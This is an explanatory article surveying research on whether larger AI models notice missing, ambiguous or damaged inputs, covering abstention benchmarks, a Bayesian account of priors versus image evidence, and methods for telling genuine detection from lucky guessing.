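# Do larger AI models notice when an input is insufficient to act on?

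## What counts as an insufficient input, and what counts as noticing it?

An insufficient input is a question, image or instruction that does not determine an answer or an action because something in it is missing, ambiguous or damaged. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions for testing AI models, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A 4 kg terrier would need 20 mg and a 40 kg shepherd 200 mg, so even a model that is good at arithmetic and pharmacology cannot work out the dose from the message, and the useful reply is to ask what the dog weighs.

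Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of their input. A figure in milligrams is a likely continuation of a question about a dose, even if the question leaves out information needed to determine the dose. Researchers have therefore tested whether models notice when an input is insufficient, and whether larger models notice more often than smaller ones. The results are hard to compare without definitions, because researchers use "insufficient" for several different situations and count several different acts as "noticing".

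### Kinds of insufficiency

The prednisone question lacks context. The owner's intent is clear, and a model could answer if it knew the dog's weight. If the owner had written only "Is the prednisone all right for her?", the intent would be unclear. The owner might be asking about the dose, the side effects or an interaction with another drug, and knowing the dog's weight would not help a model tell which.

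*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) formally distinguishes unclear intent from missing context. Solving a problem means first translating the words into variables, constraints and a target, and then computing the target. Intent is unclear when the words could translate into several problems. Context is missing when the problem is clear but the target can't be computed from the information given. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. This translates into one equation, y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1, but y can't be computed without x₀, the number she started with. *QuestBench* uses "underspecified" only for missing context, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues use it for both cases. Under the broader usage, which is handier, an input is underspecified when it lacks a detail that the person asking could have supplied.

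Missing context may be harder to spot than ambiguity. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, argue that the competing readings of an ambiguous request can be found in its wording, but nothing in the wording shows that a value is missing. The person asking often doesn't know what the model lacks, and the model can assume a value without the answer showing it.

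An input can also arrive damaged. The owner might photograph the vet's label with a blur across the line that gives the weight, and send it to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026), a test of such models, requires the reply to state that the detail is invisible or unreadable, and allows speculation only alongside that statement. Damage does not always make an input insufficient, though. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) shows photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people, with blur, bad framing or rotation. Vision-language models struggle to recognise the products, but the photographs are sufficient because sighted people still can.

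When the task is to do something, more kinds of information can be missing. *LHAW* (2026) examines how AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, failed on 33 workplace-style tasks, and sorts the missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. It also scores each removable piece of an instruction for how much the task depends on it and how easily an agent could guess it. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test for written plans. A description of a research method is not ready for use if two competent programmers could make materially different choices about the core method, with no evidence for which one its author intended.

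An insufficient input is different from a complete question whose answer the model does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The question was complete and had one right answer, which people who know Kalai could give. They argue that such guesses persist largely because tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better policy. Other questions have answers that nobody knows, and no extra detail from the user would help with those.

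The distinction matters for the question of size because more training data can teach a model someone's birthday but not the weight of a stranger's dog. Evidence that larger models are better at judging which facts they know is therefore weak evidence that they notice missing context. The same caution applies to a model's internal representations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out that a question with a missing quantity, a passage without the answer and a question that nobody can answer all call for the same behaviour, but a model need not represent them in the same way.

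### Sufficiency depends on the input, correctness does not

The most widely applicable definition comes from work on systems that search for documents and give them to a model along with the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given that context. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right sort, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. The context may even support a false answer. Because applying the definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, it can be used on live questions that have no answer key. When Gemini 1.5 Pro made this check automatically, its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

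Their best illustration is the question "What country does Ali live in?" with the context "Ali lives in Paris". The context is insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient.

The example is stricter than the one-line definition. "France" is surely a plausible answer to the bare sentence already, so Joren and colleagues must also want the context to rule out other answers. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes that requirement explicit by defining a question as answerable when the context supports exactly one valid answer, and as underspecified otherwise. Judging an input "on its own" still takes some common knowledge. The train to Marseille settles the question only for a reader who knows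 that no railway crosses the Atlantic, and two careful judges could disagree about how much such knowledge to allow.

A model that answers "France" anyway will usually be right, because Paris, France, is by far the larger place. A model's prior is what it expects before it considers the particular input, and a strong prior can lead it to a correct answer that the input does not support. Joren and colleagues found that models were often right on insufficient contexts, and they list several ways this happens. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. A model may also happen to pick the correct reading of an ambiguous question. Or the context may supply one fact the answer depends on while the model remembers another. For example, when asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, a model that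 knows the sitcom can answer from a cast list that doesn't mention it.

Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, multiple-choice medical cases with only the opening information about the patient, and forced it to pick an option. It chose correctly in 58% to 69% of cases, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full information. The instructions forbade it to ask anything, so the test didn't measure whether it would have held back from answering. The results do show that a model can score well on incomplete cases whether or not it notices that information is missing.

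Whether an unsupported but probable answer counts as a fault depends partly on the stakes. Most people would forgive a model for guessing "France", but dogs vary so much in weight that a prednisone dose guessed without knowing the dog's weight could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### From detection to a useful question

A model that handles the prednisone message well first distinguishes it from a message with enough information to act on (detection). Detection may show in the model's output or only in its internal activity. The model then declines to name a definite dose (abstention), identifies the weight as the missing information, and asks for it.

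Detection fails when the model answers "100 mg" because it has tacitly assumed that the dog weighs 20 kg. Abstention can fail even when detection succeeds. Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes write that a premise is missing, then make up a value and give a firm answer. Gu and colleagues call this the detection-to-abstention gap.

For agents, it also matters whether they notice the problem before acting. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight, discovered that no suitable seat existed, and then reported the problem. The final message reads like abstention, but the traveller has already lost the original booking. *AgentAbstain* therefore checks the agent's actions as well as its final message. When the task is to change something, the agent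 gets credit only if it took no critical action and explicitly refused or asked for clarification.

AbstentionBench is more lenient and counts expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers as abstention. It would probably accept "That depends on her weight, but a 20 kg dog would get 100 mg." An agent that ordered the tablets with the same caveat would fail Liu and colleagues' test. Abstention rates from the two are therefore not comparable, and a lower rate in one study may be due only to a stricter judge.

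"I cannot answer that" is also abstention, but it leaves the owner no better informed. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that abstention should lead to getting the missing information. To do that, the model has to locate the gap, which seems to be much of the difficulty. Ma and colleagues collected 163 descriptions of research methods with real gaps that had caused problems for people trying to implement them. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6-Sol, found and correctly classified 9.6% of the gaps, averaged across categories. The low figure is partly due to the classification requirement. Without it, the model's plain accuracy rose from 16.0% to 40.5%. When the researchers told the model what the gap was, it wrote an adequate request for the missing information 80.6% of the time.

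A model may also ask about the wrong thing, such as the dog's breed. In early 2025, Li, Kim and Wang found that leading models chose the right question from a list for over 80% of school mathematics problems but for under half of the logic and planning problems, including some they could solve when nothing was missing. Newer models get nearly all of the mathematics problems right. Huang and colleagues found that these models also reliably solve a version with several hidden quantities, and had to build a harder one. Logic problems remained difficult when the answer depended on more than one missing fact. With two facts missing, models underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking before they had enough information.

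Asking too many questions is also a failure. In programming tasks, *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) counts the turns a model takes to obtain each missing requirement, on the grounds that a string of vague queries tires the user.

### Measures, and the meaning of scale

Two rates do most of the work in what follows. Imagine that a model receives 100 sufficient and 100 insufficient questions, with these invented results:

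| | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient questions | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Insufficient questions | – | 40 | 60 |

Abstention recall is the share of insufficient inputs on which the model abstains, here 60%. False abstention is the share of sufficient inputs on which it abstains, here 10%. Both measures are needed because a model that always abstained would have perfect recall. To address this, Liu and colleagues pair every complete task with a twin that differs in one detail, and give credit only when the agent acts on the complete task and abstains on its twin. An agent that always acts or always abstains therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25% on average.

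The survey by Wen and colleagues computes recall differently, also including wrong answers to sufficient questions in the denominator. For the table, this gives 60 / (20 + 40 + 60), or 50%. If a larger model gets 15 more of the sufficient questions right but treats the insufficient ones exactly as before, its recall rises to 57% on this formula. Recall without those wrong answers in the denominator is therefore safer for comparing models of different sizes.

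Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) traces the idea to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Many systems abstain when confidence drops below some threshold. Good calibration makes that threshold meaningful, but the threshold still doesn't test whether the input is sufficient. A perfectly calibrated model could be 95% confident that Ali lives in France, and so exceed the threshold, when the input does not settle the question.

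Scale means the size of a model, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models are usually also trained with more computing power and data. Capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks, tends to rise with scale but is distinct from it, because a better-trained small model can outperform an older large one. Comparing a large model from one company with a small one from another therefore mixes size with differences in data and training methods. A within-family comparison uses models of different sizes from the same series, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They also included Llama 3.3, a later release with 70 billion parameters, so any difference between it and the Llama 3.1 model of the same size cannot come from the parameter count. Even within a family, developers may train the sizes somewhat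 differently.

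## How does prior knowledge fill in what an input lacks?

The guess that Ali lives in France is an example of reconstruction, which means using the prior to fill in a missing or damaged part of an input. Larger models have usually learned more about what is typical, so their reconstructions should be right more often, but they may also be harder to tell apart from answers based on the input. How far this is true depends on how a model combines its prior with the evidence it receives, and Bayes' rule is the natural starting point for describing that.

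### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that a vision-language model receives a photograph and the question "What animal is on the lead?" Only two answers are possible: a dog, which is usual, or a cat, which isn't. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer once the model has the image:

P(cat | image) = P(image | cat) × P(cat) / P(image)

P(dog | image) = P(image | dog) × P(dog) / P(image)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(image), the overall probability of receiving this particular picture, and leaves

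odds of a cat after the image = prior odds of a cat × P(image | cat) / P(image | dog)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the picture would be if the animal were a cat than if it were a dog. The ratio is high for a sharp photograph of a cat and lower for a blurred one. If the image is missing for reasons unrelated to the animal, the ratio is exactly 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

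In an invented example, a smaller model has only a rough idea of which animals people walk on leads and gives a dog odds of 4:1, while a larger model gives 49:1. A clear photograph of a cat favours "cat" by 200:1, and a blurred one by 8:1. With the clear photograph, the odds for a cat are 200/4, or 50:1, for the smaller model and 200/49, or about 4:1, for the larger one.

| Probability of "cat" | No image | Blurred photo of a cat | Clear photo of a cat |
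|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 20% | 67% | 98% |
| Larger model | 2% | 14% | 80% |

The larger model needs more evidence to reach the same conclusion. After the blurred photograph it still favours a dog, at 86%.

If cats really are 2% of animals on leads, "dog" is the right answer even when a blurred photograph looks like a cat. Suppose blur makes one animal in nine look like the other species, which gives the ratio of 8:1. Among 1,000 blurred photographs, about 18 of the 20 cats will look like cats, but so will about 109 of the 980 dogs. Only 14% of the cat-like pictures show cats. The smaller model would answer "cat" for every cat-like picture and make about 111 mistakes across the 1,000 photographs. The larger model would answer "dog" every time and make 20. On a test made up entirely of cats, the smaller model would score higher.

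The larger model's confidence is also calibrated. If it receives 1,000 questions without an image, it answers "dog" to each with 98% confidence and is right 980 times. A system that abstains below 90% confidence will therefore accept all of these answers without detecting that the image is missing. The same system would abstain when the larger model has the clear photograph of a cat, because the model's confidence is then only 80%. The smaller model is 80% confident without an image and 98% confident with the clear one, so the system would correctly abstain in the first case and answer in the second. This happens because the smaller model's prior is inaccurate, making it underconfident about dogs.

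Taking logarithms shows why confidence is a poor guide here:

log odds after the image = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

A model's confidence depends on both its prior and the evidence in the image, but whether the image is sufficient depends only on the evidence. A model can reach 98% confidence from a strong prior with no evidence, or from a clear image with a weak prior.

The example leaves out two things that could help a larger model. First, it assumes both models get the same evidence from a photograph, but a larger model may be better at reading blurred images. To match the smaller model's 98% on the clear photograph, the larger model would have to extract evidence of 2,450:1 instead of 200:1. Second, the example allows only two answers, dog and cat. An all-black image is easy to recognise, and a model could report that it is black whatever odds it gives to dog and cat.

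### How closely models follow the rule

Small open models combine evidence roughly by adding it to their prior. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four of them questions with two sources that disagreed, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage describing a gray one. They measured each model's log odds between the two answers with the question alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both. The log odds with the question alone are the prior. Subtracting the prior from the log odds with one source gives the evidence from that source. If the model follows Bayes' rule and treats the sources as independent, the prior and the two pieces of evidence should add up to the log odds with both sources.

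They varied the strength of the evidence by blurring the image and replacing random words in the passage. They fitted one weight for each source on cases where at most one source was damaged, then used those weights to predict the cases where both were. The weighted sum accounted for 69% to 86% of the variance, depending on the model. A rule in which the model follows the source it is more confident in did much worse, as did the strict Bayesian sum, which fixes both weights at 1. The fitted weights were below 1, so each source moved the odds less when the other was present than it did alone.

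When Barua and colleagues let the prior's coefficient vary, it came out close to 1, or almost full strength, for three models and between 0.53 and 0.66 for the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. They repeated the test on larger models from three of the families. In Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, the larger model gave the image more weight relative to a passage in the prompt than the smaller model did. In Qwen3.5, the balance between the two hardly changed. These results are mildly encouraging about size, but the study did not vary the prior separately from the evidence, so it can't show whether larger models rely more or less on what they already expect.

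### Why ordinary training permits answers without an image

A model that follows Bayes' rule could still learn to mention that an image is missing, but *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) argues in two propositions that standard training gives it almost no reason to. The paper studies mirages, which are answers that treat an absent, blank or unrelated image as if it were the evidence asked about.

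The first concerns the price of ignoring images that are present. In training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and assigns a probability to the correct answer A. Its loss is −log p(A | Q, V), which is small when that probability is high. No prediction can do better on average than the true distribution of answers. The lowest possible average loss for a model that uses the image is therefore H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer when both the question and the image are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference is

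H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the image and the answer given the question, or how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. A model that ignores the image loses only this information. If the question nearly determines the answer, the loss is tiny, and the training objective barely favors a model that uses images over one that doesn't.

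In the lead example, where 98% of the pictures show dogs and the images are clear enough to settle the question, ignoring the image adds only 0.14 bits of loss per question. If dogs and cats were equally common, it would add a full bit. The proposition compares ideal predictors, and a model with a poorer prior gains more from using the image. If the smaller model relied on its 80% for "dog", it would lose 0.36 bits per question. Better knowledge of what is typical therefore reduces the benefit of using the image. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of a vision-language model has already been trained extensively on text, so it starts with low loss on predictable questions and little error remains to train the part that handles images.

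Prior knowledge can fill a gap in the input only where the question narrows down what is missing, and real questions vary enormously in how much they do so. On questions from ten domains, including chest radiographs, documents and video frames, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image 46% of the time. That figure is higher than any single model's because each question gets five attempts. Seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the domain, so the premise that I(A; V | Q) is small holds in some domains and fails in others. The hardest questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) take their wording directly from 540 images to give away as little as possible in text. Without the images, open models answered only 1% to 9% of them correctly.

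The second proposition concerns images that are absent. Ordinary training data pair each question with the image it is about. The loss therefore contains no term for a question with no image, or with the wrong one, and puts no constraint on what the model does then. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for that question:

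p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p(a | q, v*)

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to image v given question q, and v* is the most likely image. A model with no image answers as if it had filled in the most likely one. If asked what animal is on the lead, it describes a dog, because dogs are the animals usually on leads. They also suggest why mirages tend towards alarming medical findings. Images enter collections because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a question about a scan may be abnormal.

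The form of the loss proves only that training leaves these cases open. The averaging is an assumption, and a model could in principle refuse to answer instead. The two halves of the formula also imply different levels of confidence. Averaging over likely images gives back the prior, 98% for a dog, while answering about the single most likely image would give nearly 100%, because that image clearly shows a dog. A model that answered this second way would be overconfident as well as unaware that information is missing.

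Both propositions describe the minimum of the loss over unlimited data, which actual models may not reach. Neither proposition includes model size. More training on the same kind of data would not supply the missing cases, so the remedy that Ahmed and colleagues tested adds blank and wrong images to the training set. Yet in Qwen2.5-VL, the only family in which they compared sizes, the larger released models produced fewer mirages than the smaller ones. Something about size, or about how developers train larger models, must offset the weaker incentive to look at the image.

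### Image clarity against prior strength

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) measured whether models follow an image or their trained expectations when the two conflict. Their main test uses images from WHOOPS, a collection of pictures that defy common sense. One shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. The model completes a statement about the picture, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "eagle", the answer in the image, and "parrot", the expected answer. An item counts for a model only if the model gives the expected answer a higher probability when it has no image. This left between 391 and 425 items for each of eleven open models, which span eight ways of connecting images to a language model.

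With undamaged images, the image won in 64% to 82% of these conflicts. The researchers then added blur or noise in steps, and fitted the formula

logit P(image wins) = a log τ − bπ + c

The left side, a logit, is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the answer in the image. τ is the clarity of the image, which is 1 for an undamaged picture and 1/(1 + σ²) for one with a blur radius of σ pixels, with a similar expression for noise. π is the strength of the prior on that item, measured as the model's preference for the expected answer when it has no image, minus the average preference over all items. The weights a and b show how strongly clarity and the prior affect the outcome, and c is a baseline. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule in logarithms, with clarity in place of the likelihood ratio.

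For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, the weight on log τ (a) is 0.31 and the weight on the strength of the prior (b) is 0.22. A prior stronger by one unit lowers the odds that the model follows the image by about a fifth. A blur radius of 8 pixels makes log τ about −4.2, which cuts those odds to roughly a quarter of their value without blur. In the data, the share of conflicts in which the model followed the image fell from 73% to 36%.

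Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In the other, Gemma-3-12B, the uncertainty range for the prior's weight included zero. The two effects were mostly additive. In seven fits with the damage applied at the resolution the model receives, the strongest blur lowered the image's win rate by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak, middling or strong. Resolution matters because some models shrink every picture before processing it, which removes most of the blur applied to the full-size original and brings a down to nearly zero.

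The influence of the prior appears to be causal. When Vankadaru and DuTell prefixed the statement with text that strengthened or weakened the expectation, the decisions of three LLaVA models moved in the predicted direction. The effect was 1.7 to 3 times as large as comparisons between different items had suggested.

The formula still predicts individual decisions poorly. Deviance measures how badly predicted probabilities fit a set of yes-or-no outcomes, and the two cues together accounted for only 3% to 10% of it on items left out of the fitting. This is far below the 69% to 86% in the study by Barua and colleagues, but the two studies predict different things from different measurements. Barua's team predicted the size of a preference, and measured the evidence in each image by asking the model about that image alone. The formula here predicts individual decisions and uses blur radius,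 which is the same whether the eagle fills the frame or is barely visible.

Whether a model follows the image or its prior depends heavily on which part of the image is damaged. On heavily blurred images, restoring only the object that contradicted the prior raised the rate at which answers followed the image by 10 to 35 points in nine models. That object typically covered about a tenth of the pixels, and restoring an equal area elsewhere did little. An image can therefore be mostly intact and still lack the one region that would outweigh the model's expectation.

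The results also depart from Bayes' rule. If an image added a fixed amount of evidence, each extra unit of preference for the expected answer without the image should add one unit of preference with the image. In ten models it added only 0.57 to 0.88 of a unit, although the uncertainty range included 1 for three of them. The models may discount strong priors once they have an image, or noise in the measurement of the prior may have shrunk the estimate.

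### Models of different sizes

The researchers ran some of the same tests on models of other sizes from four of the families. The table gives the two fitted weights and the results for undamaged images.

| Model | Image wins | Clarity weight a | Prior weight b |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 79% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 78% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
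| LFM2-VL-1.6B | 76% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 77% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

At every size, models follow the image more often when it is clearer and less often when the prior is stronger. Within a family, the rate at which the image wins changes by about one point with size, and the prior's weight follows no steady trend. These models don't show the pattern in the invented example, where the larger model was much slower to accept a clear image of something unusual.

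That does not mean that larger models have weaker or equally strong priors. The weight b measures how much the outcome changes between items with weaker and stronger priors for the same model. Because π is relative to the model's own average, a model could have stronger expectations on every item without its b changing. The win rate would also stay flat if larger models had stronger priors and read images correspondingly better. Each model faces only the conflicts in which its own prior favours the expected answer, so two sizes don't face quite the same items. InstructBLIP-13B kept 324, and the 7B version kept 403. Because every model had to choose between two answers, the results don't show whether a larger one would have reported that an image was too blurred to use.

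Vankadaru and DuTell also ran the image tests on three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three were less likely to choose the answer shown in the image when the image was damaged, so strong models also depend on image clarity.

Size had a less consistent effect in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026), which tests a different kind of conflict. It uses diagrams of how a program's parts relate to one another, with some relations reversed from what the parts' names suggest, and compares models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 or 38 billion parameters. On one set of reversed diagrams, accuracy rose with size in the Qwen3 family but fell with size in InternVL3.5. On a second set, most of the larger open models scored below the 2-billion-parameter version. Larger models can therefore rely more on their expectations, at least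 when the image contradicts them.

### Expectations supplied in the prompt

The most favourable evidence for larger models comes from *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which puts the expectation in the prompt. It uses 124 scenes, nearly all made with an image generator. Each scene contains an object that is out of place, and an edited copy of the scene lacks an object that one would expect. The model must answer yes or no to whether an object is there. For the out-of-place object, the question comes either on its own or after a sentence that begins "I suspect there is no" and names the object. Stronger versions replace "suspect" with "believe" and then "am certain". The picture stays the same across these versions, so any change in the answers comes from the wording.

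As the prompt's wording became more certain, many open models denied the presence of more objects that were in the picture, and several also reported more objects that were absent. The effect was generally weaker in larger models. In tests on four sizes of InternVL2.5, cropping the picture around the object reduced denials at every level of certainty, and stronger wording increased them at every level of cropping. The two effects were roughly separate, much like the effects of clarity and prior strength in WHOOPS.

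To compare models, Wang and colleagues averaged each model's errors over the levels of wording, for present and absent objects, and subtracted the result from 100. InternVL2.5's score rose from 37 at 2 billion parameters to 66 at 8 billion, then was 59 at 38 billion and 64 at 78 billion. Qwen2.5-VL scored 53 at 3 billion, 63 at 32 billion and 62 at 72 billion. InstructBLIP improved from 8 to 14 between its two sizes, but LLaVA-1.5 fell from 22 to 14. The commercial models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 81 and 91.

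The score overstates resistance to the prompt itself because it also counts errors on the neutral question. Larger models tended to make fewer of those errors, so some of their advantage comes from perceiving the images more accurately. The opposing sentence is also a claim by the user, not a prior like the one in the invented example, so a model that gives way to it may be deferring to the user instead of relying on its own expectations. A model can resist such claims better and still have stronger expectations from training. InternVL may be an example, though the evidence comes from two generations of the family. The larger InternVL2.5 models mostly resisted the user's claims better than the smallest one, while larger InternVL3.5 models were less accurate on reversed diagrams.

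## How can an experiment tell noticing from good guessing?

When a model names the right animal in a badly blurred photograph, it may have used the little detail left in the image, or it may have guessed from its prior. Larger models could be better at both without noticing that the photograph is inadequate. To tell reading, guessing and noticing apart, an experimenter has to control how much evidence the model receives, test what it answers with no evidence, and let it decline to answer.

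### Degrading the evidence in steps

A graded-degradation experiment shows a model the same item at several levels of damage. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) added noise or blur to medical images in 15 steps, from the clean image to an all-black one. They followed only items that the model answered correctly and confidently on the clean image, because an error on a damaged image reveals little about the effect of the damage if the model also fails on the clean one. For MedGemma, a medical vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, between 33% and 59% of the items in each of three collections qualified. Two other models gave much the same response to almost every image in a collection, which left too few items to follow.

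One correct answer is weak evidence that a model read the image. When Hao and Floresca reversed the order of the answer options, only 40% to 86% of the sampled items still qualified. Selecting items by one correct answer also favours questions that a model can guess. One sample had 128 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, with equal numbers of each answer. MedGemma got 72% of them right when it was given a black image and forced to choose, probably because questions with guessable wording were more likely to enter the sample. Requiring a correct answer under several option orders removes some lucky guesses, but the experimenter still has to measure guessability separately.

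Researchers should fix the levels of damage in advance and include levels severe enough that a model ought to abstain. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to photographs and measured it by visibility in metres. Five small models lost most of their accuracy as visibility fell from about 16 to 4 metres. The five fog levels in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, correspond to visibilities of 110 to 55 metres. Even the worst of them barely affected accuracy, so a test using only those levels would not have shown whether the models abstain when they should.

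Levels with the same name may also remove different amounts of information. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) degrades images and text on parallel scales matched by position, not severity, so "heavy" damage to the text may remove more than "heavy" damage to the image. Text can also become insufficient all at once. The prednisone question from earlier can't be answered once the dog's weight is gone, so a scale for text might count missing facts instead of corrupted letters.

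### Where an input becomes insufficient

The experimenter has to decide at what level an image stops being sufficient. Hao and Floresca put the boundary where the model's share of confident, correct answers fell to the score it could get by always giving the most common answer in the sample. At that boundary, MedGemma still committed to an answer on 16% of blurred retinal photographs. When they calculated the most common answer's share from all qualifying items instead of the balanced sample, the boundary moved two levels earlier and the figure rose to 72%. Because the boundary depends on the model's performance, it would also differ between model sizes.

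Experts can judge, independently of the model, when an input becomes insufficient. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists a continuous range of damage for each type of corruption. The radiologists marked one threshold at which the diagnostic features remained intact and another at which diagnosis was hard but still feasible. They also reviewed the damaged images and discarded any that had lost the features needed for the answer. The remaining images are all sufficient, so they test whether a model can interpret damaged images, and a model that abstained on them would be wrong. A test of noticing also needs images too damaged for the experts to answer from.

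A model might detect patterns that people can't see. If its forced answers stay above chance beyond the experts' limit, on questions where all answers are equally likely beforehand, the image still holds evidence the model can use. The experimenter should then treat that level as uncertain and not count every answer there as a failure to notice.

The last step is to remove the image completely, preferably testing both a blank image and an image from another item. This also tests the questions. In a pilot study, Fauzan and Surya's models scored only 11% to 16% on blank images, which is below chance, probably because the models expected the wrong options more than the right one. Fauzan and Surya redrew the options so that each type of object was about as likely to appear as a wrong option as to be the answer. Accuracy on blank images then rose to between 24% and 30%, close to the chance rate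 of 25%.

Recording each item's whole trajectory shows differences that an average at the final level would hide. One item may go straight from correct to abstention, while another passes through several confident errors first. Hao and Floresca's trajectories also showed a false recovery. On the black image, MedGemma diagnosed actinic keratosis for all 346 pictures of skin lesions, so the 64 cases that really were actinic keratosis went from wrong back to correct when the last of the evidence disappeared.

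### Damage that never reaches the model

Many vision-language models shrink pictures before processing them, so most of the blur in a full-size file may never reach the model. Shrinking a picture from 2,000 pixels wide to 336 reduces a blur radius of 8 pixels to about 1.3. Random noise also fades, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Fog is less affected, since averaging does not restore lost contrast.

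Vankadaru and DuTell measured this effect in three models that resize every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. The precision weight, their formula's weight on image clarity, was 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01 when they damaged the full-size image. It rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 when they applied the same levels of damage after resizing, while the weight on the prior hardly changed. In one model, InstructBLIP-7B, the strongest blur on the full-size image lowered the share of conflicts in which the model followed the image only from 79% to 77%. The same blur applied after resizing lowered it to 37%.

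If a larger model accepts a different image resolution from a smaller one, the same file may be more damaged when it reaches one model than the other, and the difference may look like an effect of model size. Experimenters should therefore save the image each model receives and check the damage there. This correction can make models look better or worse. When Hao and Floresca damaged images at MedGemma's input size instead of the original size, the change in the share of items with a committed answer at the boundary ranged from a 16-point fall to a 9-point rise.

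### Why abstention recall alone misleads

Suppose that a smaller and a larger model receive the same sufficient and insufficient inputs, and abstain at these invented rates:

| | Insufficient inputs flagged | Sufficient inputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Larger model | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The smaller model has the higher abstention recall, but it also flags many sufficient inputs. If there are 100 sufficient and 100 insufficient inputs, 60 of its 90 flags are right, compared with 50 of 55 for the larger model.

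Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can measure separately how well a model distinguishes sufficient from insufficient inputs and how willing it is to abstain. The theory assumes that each input produces some amount of internal evidence that something is missing. This amount follows a normal curve for each kind of input, with a higher average for insufficient inputs. The model abstains when the amount exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to abstain.

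Let H be the hit rate, which here is abstention recall, and F the false abstention rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.05) ≈ −1.645. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the smaller model, d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524) ≈ 0.78 and c = −½ (0.253 − 0.524) ≈ 0.14. For the larger model, d′ = 0 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.64 and c = −½ (0 − 1.645) ≈ 0.82. The larger model separates insufficient inputs from sufficient ones about twice as well and has a much stricter threshold for abstaining. If a different prompt made it flag 30% of sufficient inputs, as the smaller model does, it would flag about 87% of insufficient ones. If the smaller model flagged only 5% of sufficient inputs, as the larger one does, its recall would drop to 19%.

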